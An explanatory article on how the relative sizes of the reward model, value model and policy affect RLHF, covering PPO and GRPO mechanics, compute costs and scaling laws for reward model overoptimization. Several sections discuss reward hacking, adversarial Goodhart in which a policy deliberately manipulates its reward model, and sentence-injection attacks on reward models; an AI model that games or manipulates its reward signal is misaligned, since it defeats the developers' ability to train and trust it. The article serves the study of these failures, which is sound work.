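# How the relative sizes of the reward model, value model and policy affect RLHF

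## The models in RLHF training and where their sizes enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. It usually follows pretraining on large amounts of text, which teaches the model to continue what it reads, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches it to respond to requests. In RLHF, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. People can't judge every response a model writes during training, so developers train a second model on a fixed set of these comparisons and use its scores instead. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained the scoring model on about 93,000 comparisons and then used it to score a million summaries.

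An RLHF training run uses several language models. The policy is the model being trained, and it generates the responses. The reward model scores each finished response. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for RLHF, adds a value model, often called the critic, which predicts the final reward from a partial response. A frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference model, is used to measure how far the policy has moved. Because it is a copy, the reference model is the same size as the policy, but the reward and value models can be any size. For example, a policy with 70 billion parameters (70B) can train against a 7B reward model, or a 7B policy against a 70B reward model.

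### One training step

*RPEG* (2026), a paper on making this kind of training more efficient, splits a PPO step into six operations: one generation, three forward passes (reading text without changing any weights) and two updates. In the Reddit experiment, the prompt is a post of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy writes a summary of up to 53 tokens, one at a time, and the program records the probability the policy gave to each. The other three models then each read the whole text in a single pass. The reference model supplies the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens, the reward model supplies one number for the whole summary, and the value model supplies a prediction at every token. The two updates then make the policy more likely to write the tokens that turned out better than predicted and less likely to write those that turned out worse, and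 move the value model's predictions toward the actual rewards.

The reward model does not change during this training. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that freezing it keeps the target fixed, whereas the value model estimates what the *current* policy will earn, which shifts with every update. The value model therefore has to keep learning for as long as the policy does. This difference greatly affects the computing resources each model needs, as the arithmetic below shows.

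### The reward model's loss

A reward model typically starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with a new output layer that produces a single number. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The difference in scores gives the probability of that preference, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability:

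$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad L_{\text{RM}}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two equal scores mean a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the result. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The loss uses only the score at the final token. The network also produces numbers at earlier tokens, but these are meaningless. In one example, it gave −4.87 at the first token and 0.65, the real score, at the last.

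### The objective, and how it goes wrong

PPO trains the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score while staying near the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL distance. It is computed by sampling responses from the trained policy, dividing each one's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios, which gives a distance in nats. At a distance of one nat, a typical response is about 2.7 times as probable as it was before training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this distance is penalized. Huang and colleagues used 0.05, so a distance of 20 nats cancels one point of reward. In practice, the program spreads the penalty over the response. Each token receives $-\beta$ times its own log-ratio,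 which can be positive or negative, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. The policy trains on the reward model's score, which is called the proxy reward. Researchers check the result against a gold reward, a trusted score that ideally comes from people. Human labels are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6B reward model as the gold standard instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. Both rise at first, but past some point the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. The gold reward follows a simple formula in the KL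 distance, with coefficients that depend on the reward model's size. Much of this overoptimization comes from reward hacking, in which the policy increases its proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors rather than by giving better responses.

Two runs by Huang and colleagues illustrate this. Both had a 1B policy, and they ended with a KL divergence of about 50 and 85 nats from the initial policy. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards, but they still ended with a higher penalized reward. Yet GPT-3.5, as an outside judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had started running whole sentences together without spaces.

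Training is not the only way to push on a proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. No weights change, but the responses that come out follow a different distribution, whose KL distance from the original is known exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 4 samples has a KL distance of 0.64 nats from the initial policy, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 only about 10. Best-of-n is a convenient way to test a reward model without training anything. However, its KL distances can't be compared directly with those of reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found needs far more KL distance for the same amount of optimization.

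### From a score to an update

One score for a whole response is a crude signal, since some of its tokens helped and others did not. PPO weights each token by its advantage $A_t$, meaning how much better things turned out than expected at that point. The simplest update would raise each token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, but several such updates on the same batch of responses can change the policy destructively. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put a limit on the change. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximizes

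$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

(the loss is the same expression with a minus sign). With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors. If an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way, the unclipped term applies and the gradient can still correct it. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and training without a limit averaged −0.39. Those networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the margin may not carry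 over to language models. The Reddit experiment also used $\varepsilon=0.2$.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves in a single step from the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits its total drift from the reference model.

The advantage itself comes from the value model, by way of a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyzed for simulated walking robots. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the response up to, but not including, token $t$, let $V(s_t)$ be the value model's prediction there, and let $r_t$ be the reward at that token. Then

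$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t), \qquad A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The quantity $\delta_t$ measures how much the prediction changed when token $t$ appeared. The advantage adds up these changes from token $t$ onward, and the parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the later ones count. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that arrive later, but RLHF usually sets it to 1, which leaves them unchanged.

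For example, suppose that a response has three tokens, the value model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 before them, the final score is 1.0, and the KL penalty is zero. The surprises are then 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0$, these are the advantages, and the second token's is negative because the prediction fell after it. With $\lambda=1$, the sum simplifies to the final score minus the prediction before each token, so the advantages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0.95$, a common starting point according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are 0.75, 0.47 and 0.6.

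$\lambda$ sets how much the update depends on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$, the update depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the value model supplies only a baseline to subtract from the real outcome, and the update is noisier. According to the 2015 analysis, a $\lambda$ below 1 biases the update only when the value model is inaccurate, whereas a $\gamma$ below 1 biases it however accurate the value model is.

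### GRPO: no value model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline in a cheaper way. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its distance from the group average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas PPO can give different tokens different advantages. If all the scores in a group are equal, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The group average is also less reliable in smaller groups, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods. GRPO's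 attraction is that it doesn't need a value model, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as typically the same size as the policy.

### Three size relations

The "size of the reward model" can mean its size relative to the policy or to the value model, and the value model's size can also be compared with the policy's. A mismatch has a different effect in each case.

The reward model's size relative to the policy can affect how accurately the training objective reflects human preferences. Larger reward models tend to agree with people more often. Huang and colleagues measured 63% agreement on held-out comparisons at 1B, 67% at 2.8B and 69% at 6.9B. When the reward model wrongly ranks one response above another, training pushes the policy toward the worse one. A large policy might also write responses whose differences a small reward model cannot detect, or find errors in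 the reward model that a smaller policy would not. These effects of relative size need to be tested separately from the effect of the reward model's own accuracy, because the size ratio would not matter if only that accuracy did.

The value model mainly affects how noisy the policy's updates are. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that subtracting from the reward any quantity that depends only on the text before a token leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. At $\lambda=1$, a poor value model therefore makes training noisier without changing its target. Below 1, its errors also bias the update. In both cases, the reward model still defines what counts as a good response.

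The relative sizes of the reward model and the value model matter mostly for the choice of initial weights. The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so the two are the same size. Someone who wants a 70B reward model and a 7B value model needs another starting point, perhaps a second, smaller reward model. Engineering shortcuts also tie the sizes together. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's training toolkit, which runs the reward model and the value model as one job and swaps the weights in and out. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) went further and ran all four roles on a single base model with small sets of add-on weights, which saves a lot of memory and makes every size ratio one.

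GRPO removes both relations that involve the value model. Only the one between reward model and policy is left.

### What the sizes cost

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for estimating compute and memory. A forward pass takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and an update, which runs forward and then backward, takes about 6. A model under training occupies 16 bytes per parameter, for its weights, gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and the running averages that the optimizer keeps. A frozen model occupies 2 bytes per parameter. The table applies this rule to a 70B policy, first with 7B reward and value models, then with both at 70B. It assumes one update per batch. The policy and the value model each run forward once before their update, so each takes about 8 operations per parameter for each token.

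| Model | Role in the step | Memory, 7B companions | Memory, 70B companions | Billion operations per token, 7B companions | Billion operations per token, 70B companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (70B) | trained | 1,120 GB | 1,120 GB | 560 | 560 |
| Reference (70B) | forward only | 140 GB | 140 GB | 140 | 140 |
| Reward model | forward only | 14 GB | 140 GB | 14 | 140 |
| Value model | trained | 112 GB | 1,120 GB | 56 | 560 |
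| Total | | 1,386 GB | 2,520 GB | 770 | 1,400 |

Going from small to large companions multiplies both memory and compute by about 1.8, and nearly all of the extra memory belongs to the value model. Enlarging only the reward model to 70B adds 126 GB, or 9%. Enlarging only the value model adds 1,008 GB, or 73%. A big reward model is cheap next to a big value model, and it can be cheaper still in practice: as Besta and colleagues point out, developers can compress a frozen model or move it to other hardware. (A reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict loses some of this advantage, since it has to generate text token by token like the policy.)

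*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, estimates that GRPO saves close to half the run's memory by dropping the value model. This fits the 70B case, where the same figures give the value model 44% of the memory, but with a 7B value model the share would be 8%.

The table leaves out two large items. One is the intermediate results that a model stores for the backward pass. For full PPO on a 7B model, Santacroce and colleagues estimated that these take 101 GB per GPU, compared with 112 GB for the models themselves. The other is generation, which is the same in both cases and is slow because tokens are produced one at a time. When Shen and colleagues trained a 70B policy with a 70B value model on twelve machines of eight GPUs each, generation took 36 of the 54 seconds in a step. The value model and reward model used four of the twelve machines and ran in parallel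 with the policy side, which waited only a hundredth of a second for the value model. When Li and colleagues ran a 4B policy and a 4B value model on one machine, the value model took 189 of the 582 seconds in each step, or about a third.

### Parameter count as a stand-in

Parameter count determines how much memory each model needs, but it is only a proxy for the model's capability, which affects the quality of training. Data matters too. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models are also not always more accurate. On one batch of the Reddit comparisons, Huang and colleagues' 1B reward model agreed with people 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the 2.8B model and 75% for the 6.9B model, although the 1B model was the weakest overall.

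Some architectures can't be sized with a single number. Qwen3-235B, which Wang and colleagues cover in their survey, is a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, of which it uses 22 billion for any one token. Its memory use depends on the larger number and its compute per token on the smaller, so it is not obvious which to compare with a conventional 70B model. Size comparisons are therefore cleanest when they use one model family and one set of training comparisons, as the synthetic and Reddit experiments both did.

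## How overoptimization depends on reward model size

Most quantitative claims about reward model size trace back to synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and varied the size of the proxy reward model a thousandfold.

The gold reward model was the 6B model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following assistant. It always marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The team trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They left out two proxies smaller than 3M, which did little better than chance. Every model came from the GPT-3 family, and the policy had already been fine-tuned on human-written answers. The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so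 a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design, explains that the gold model is much larger than the proxies to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy, at 3B parameters, was half the size of the gold model and from the same family, so its gold model was probably easier to learn from than people are.

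One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12M-parameter proxy reward model, the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At 100 samples, the best was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

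### Two formulas and their peaks

For small changes, KL distance grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues therefore defined $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and looked for formulas in $d$ that matched the average gold reward. They settled on one for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

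Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. In both formulas, $\alpha$ drives the early gain and $\beta$ drives the later loss.

The peaks follow from setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the gold reward peaks at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

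For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}, \qquad R^*=d^*\big(\alpha-(\alpha-\beta)\big)=\beta d^*$$

The exponential makes the second peak very sensitive to $\beta$. The table below shows the effect of lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4, using made-up coefficients and keeping $\alpha=1$.

| KL distance (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.5 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
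|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 54.6 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 148.4 | −3.05 | 0.00 |

In the RL formula, a 20% cut in $\beta$ raises the peak reward by about a third and makes the KL distance at the peak 2.7 times as large. In the best-of-n formula, the same cut raises the peak reward by 25%, whatever $\alpha$ is. Optimizing past the peak eventually erases the whole gain, at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance in the RL formula and 4 times in the best-of-n formula.

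The best-of-n formula has better support than the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing samples only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fit when they checked it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the RL formula after seeing all the data and trying several other forms. It also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, which can't be right, and they say it probably fails there. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated much worse. A power law, $d(\alpha-\beta d^{\gamma})$, also fixes the slope but needs a third coefficient, and in the best fits $\gamma$ was so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

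The horizontal axis also has a small problem, because the formula for the best-of-n distance is only an upper bound, though it is widely treated as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this. If a model has just two possible answers, equally likely, the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same response rarely appears twice among the n samples. That is usually a fair assumption for paragraph-length answers, but less so for short ones, such as answers to riddles.

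### What a larger reward model changes

As the reward model grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly in both formulas, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the RL formula, one value of $\alpha$ worked for every size from 3M to 3B parameters, so only $\beta$ depended on size. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ also changed with size.

Since $\log 1=0$, the coefficient $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ is the gold reward at a distance of one nat. A constant $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ therefore means that small and large reward models produce about the same improvement early in training. Later, the small model's curve levels off sooner. A larger reward model may therefore help little if training stops early, but a lot if it continues for a long time.

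The logarithmic trend can't continue indefinitely, because $\beta$ would eventually reach zero and then turn negative. The trend also has an end point in this setup, because a 6B proxy with enough data could in principle copy the 6B gold model. Human preferences have no known parameter count, so the experiment does not show how large a reward model would have to be for overoptimization to be negligible in practice.

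Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in almost all of their RL runs. In a separate sweep, with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model, they varied the penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. At any given distance, the penalized policies earned more *proxy* reward but no measurably higher gold reward. The team warns that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings, and it comes from one pair of model sizes.

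RL and best-of-n also look more alike when one plots gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL. KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in RL, but only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. In the proxy-reward comparison, RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reaches a higher gold peak.

### Evidence for the shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error, and they suspected that deeper theoretical reasons lay behind them. For the best-of-n formula, at short distances, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, have since supplied one. They start from a standard result: the policy that earns the most proxy reward for a given KL distance multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{t r}$, where $r$ is its proxy score and $t$ sets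 the strength of optimization, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For small distances, they show that the gain in true quality is

$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+B\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad A=\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where $J$ is true quality and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the proxy score. With $A$ as $\alpha$ and $-B$ as $\beta$, this is the best-of-n formula. If true quality has a variance of 1, $A$ is just the correlation between proxy and quality multiplied by 1.41, so a correlation of 0.7 gives an $\alpha$ of about 1.

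Choi and colleagues estimated the two coefficients from repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and used them to predict gains on other items from the same datasets. The two-term formula had smaller errors than the first term alone, but they tested it only up to 0.1 nats, about a hundredth of the distance that Gao and colleagues covered with best-of-n. In an actual training run, the gain was about half of what the idealized reweighting would give. A negative $B$ means that the gains are slowing, but Choi and colleagues do not treat it as a forecast of decline.

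The local theory implies that a larger reward model should have a higher $\alpha$, because it should correlate better with the gold model. It is therefore odd that $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ stays constant across reward model sizes. The most likely explanation is that $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ isn't really an initial slope, since the RL formula breaks down near zero.

*RePO* (2025), a method that trains on preferences directly without a separate reward model, reuses the RL formula but replaces KL distance with the average reward margin during training and gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula still fit well. Neither *RePO* nor the work of Choi and colleagues tests how $\beta$ depends on reward model size. On that question, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of how various risks change with scale, lists one other result in the same direction. A 6.9B model overoptimized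 less than a 1B model under direct preference training, where the policy serves as its own implicit reward model.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward in best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. With a good enough reward model, the true reward could keep rising over any range of n that anyone would use.

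### Two kinds of error

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpreted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using an existing classification of the ways this can happen.

They connect $\alpha$ with plain noise, or *regressional* Goodhart. Suppose that the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and that both are normally distributed. Then the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is

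$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the fraction is 0.8, so a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1.6 points better. The other 0.4 points come from selecting responses that the reward model happens to overrate. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$, so on this reading the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ measures how much reward is lost to noise per unit of $d$.

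The formula can't explain overoptimization, because the fraction is always positive, so gold reward always rises with proxy reward, though by less than the proxy suggests. This conclusion doesn't require a normal distribution. If the score is the sum of quality $X$ and error $Z$, the weight $e^{tr}$ above is the product of $e^{tX}$ and $e^{tZ}$. When the error is independent of quality, $e^{tZ}$ favors good and bad responses equally and drops out of the average, which leaves a reweighting toward quality that gets stronger as $t$ grows.

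This argument holds only if extreme errors are rare enough for the averages to exist. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are not so rare, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward at almost no KL distance from the initial policy without being any better. When errors are light-tailed and independent, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The two open reward models examined in the paper, one built on Pythia 1.4B and one with 7B parameters, had score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed, but the paper concedes that errors are probably not independent in practice.

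That failure is the likelier culprit. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization carries the responses outside the range that the reward model saw in training. Length is their example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, and it keeps doing so at lengths where the extra words no longer help. There the error depends on the response in a systematic way, and pursuing it can make answers worse. (Length can also mislead within the familiar range, if informative answers merely happen to be long. They call this *causal* Goodhart and expect it to act much like noise.)

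On this reading, the decline of $\beta$ with size means that larger reward models hold up better on unfamiliar responses, but they are not more robust in every setting. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on three reward models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters, from the same series and trained on 26 million preference pairs. Attacks that inject sentences succeeded more often on larger models, and the 3B model was generally the hardest to fool. A deliberate attack searches for the reward model's worst errors, whereas PPO from an ordinary starting policy finds errors near that policy's responses, so the two tests can easily give different results.

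### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of data by training 12M-parameter reward models on different numbers of comparisons and optimizing policies against them. For best-of-n, they tried every combination of data size and model size. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. But unlike with parameter count, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clean trend with data size.

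Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and this threshold was not much lower for large models than for small ones. Above it, large models generally improved faster with more data. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that the shared threshold contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and could be an artifact. Too few training steps do not seem to explain the threshold. Averaged over model sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

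"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" hypothesizes that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their sizes and amounts of training data. If so, parameter count would matter only through its effect on accuracy, and a small reward model trained on enough comparisons could replace a large one. The paper plots validation loss against the gold reward from best-of-n sampling at n = 1,000 and calls the result weak evidence for the hypothesis.

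The missing law for data came in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the attainable gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others, at least if the rewards of different responses are independent. An optimizer can therefore do no better than find the best of those $2M$. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the data limit the gain over the average to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$. A separate argument shows that no policy within $K$ nats of the initial policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect information about rewards. (Choi and colleagues' formula gives the same $\sqrt{2K}$ for a proxy that correlates perfectly with quality.)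 The smaller limit applies, so the useful KL distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and ten times as many comparisons increase it by about 2.3 nats.

For the test, a 70B gold reward model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the team trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on subsets of as few as 600. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. For the 0.6B proxies, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while $\log M$ explained 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3% and $M$ 57.1%. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit clearly better than $\log M$ only for the two larger proxy sizes. The pattern mostly held when the team added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

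So returns to data diminish very quickly once the reward model has learned anything. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%. But Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons each, so the improvement may come partly from more varied prompts. They also trained no policies, and only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed one. And they fitted each proxy size separately, so there is still no single formula a developer could use to decide whether to spend on parameters or on comparisons.

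### A larger policy against the same reward model

The experiments so far vary the size of the reward model and keep the policy fixed. If the ratio between the two sizes determined overoptimization, making the policy five times larger should have about the same effect as making the reward model five times smaller, and the gold reward should peak earlier and lower. Gao and colleagues tested this with policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against reward models of 12M and 3B, so the policy ranged from 0.4 to 500 times the size of the reward model.

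The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same too. The gap is how much the proxy overestimated the gold reward, so it is a reasonable measure of how far a policy exploited the reward model. By that measure, the larger policy exploited it no more than the smaller one did. The larger policy also moved less in KL over the same number of training steps, whereas a faster learner would be expected to move more.

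This surprised the team, which offers only a tentative explanation. Training against a reward can be seen as reweighting what the starting policy already tends to write. A larger policy may simply be a better model of the human-written answers it began from. It would then start with a higher score and have less to gain, and its size would not make it better at exploiting the reward model's errors.

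In these experiments, overoptimization depended heavily on the reward model's own size and barely on its size relative to the policy. The reward models spanned three orders of magnitude in size, but only two policies were tested. Gao and colleagues called the policy result "very preliminary", and Canale's review classes it as weak dependence, noting that it covers two sizes. Not all later tests with more policy sizes agree with this result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that an 8B policy peaked well before a 4B one under some judges, although they counted training steps rather than KL distance.

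There is a more basic reason the result may not hold for current models. Gao and colleagues expected none of their policies to be capable of *adversarial* Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model, and they warned that the formulas may break down once policies are capable of it. A 6B model from the GPT-3 era may exploit a reward model no better than a 1.2B one because both are bad at it. Their setup also leaves out a problem that probably gets worse with a stronger policy, which is that people can prefer an answer that only looks right. This can't happen with their gold model because it defines what is correct.

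## Reward model sizes in published training runs

The synthetic experiments support using large reward models, but the best-known early RLHF run, InstructGPT, used a fairly small one. OpenAI trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters with a single 6B reward model, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of the reward model. The value model also had 6B parameters.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives two reasons for not using 175B reward models, both mainly about the value model. Reward models of that size could reach a lower validation loss, but "their training was more unstable", which made them worse starting points for the value model. They would also have greatly increased the computational requirements of PPO. By the same memory rule as before, a 6B reward model and a 6B value model together take up 108 GB, while a 175B pair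 would take up 3,150 GB, of which the reward model accounts for only 350 GB.

OpenAI also saw little benefit in a larger reward model. It reported that 6B reward models led to "equally strong PPO models" in preliminary experiments, but gave no figures. The 6B model was not obviously inaccurate, either. In a separate check, OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

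A small reward model became the usual choice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF, still described the reward model as "usually much smaller than the language model".

### Reward models as large as the policy

Anthropic trained its 2022 assistant, which had 52B parameters, against a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) of the same size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also describes a test of whether larger preference models are harder to exploit.

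The team split its human comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half, at seven sizes from 13M to 52B. It then trained policies of the same seven sizes against the first-half models and scored them with the second-half models, which had not been used to train any policy. One set of runs used the 52B preference model for every policy, and the other used a preference model of the same size as the policy. The 13M policy was therefore trained once with a preference model 4,000 times its size and once with one of its own size.

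In every run, the training and held-out scores agreed early, but the held-out score was lower later. Larger preference models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on a held-out 52B model. This matches the synthetic experiments, where reward model size mattered little at first and a lot later. The match is more convincing because the preferences here came from people.

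The held-out score is a cheap substitute for new human labels, but it isn't conclusive. Two preference models trained on halves of the same dataset can make the same errors, and a policy that exploits those errors would score well on both. The results for small policies are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of the comparison data came from 52B models, so a small policy's responses were unlike most of the data that every preference model was trained on, and some of those runs became unstable and ended early. Even so, human raters judged that policies more than fifty times smaller than the 52B one improved.

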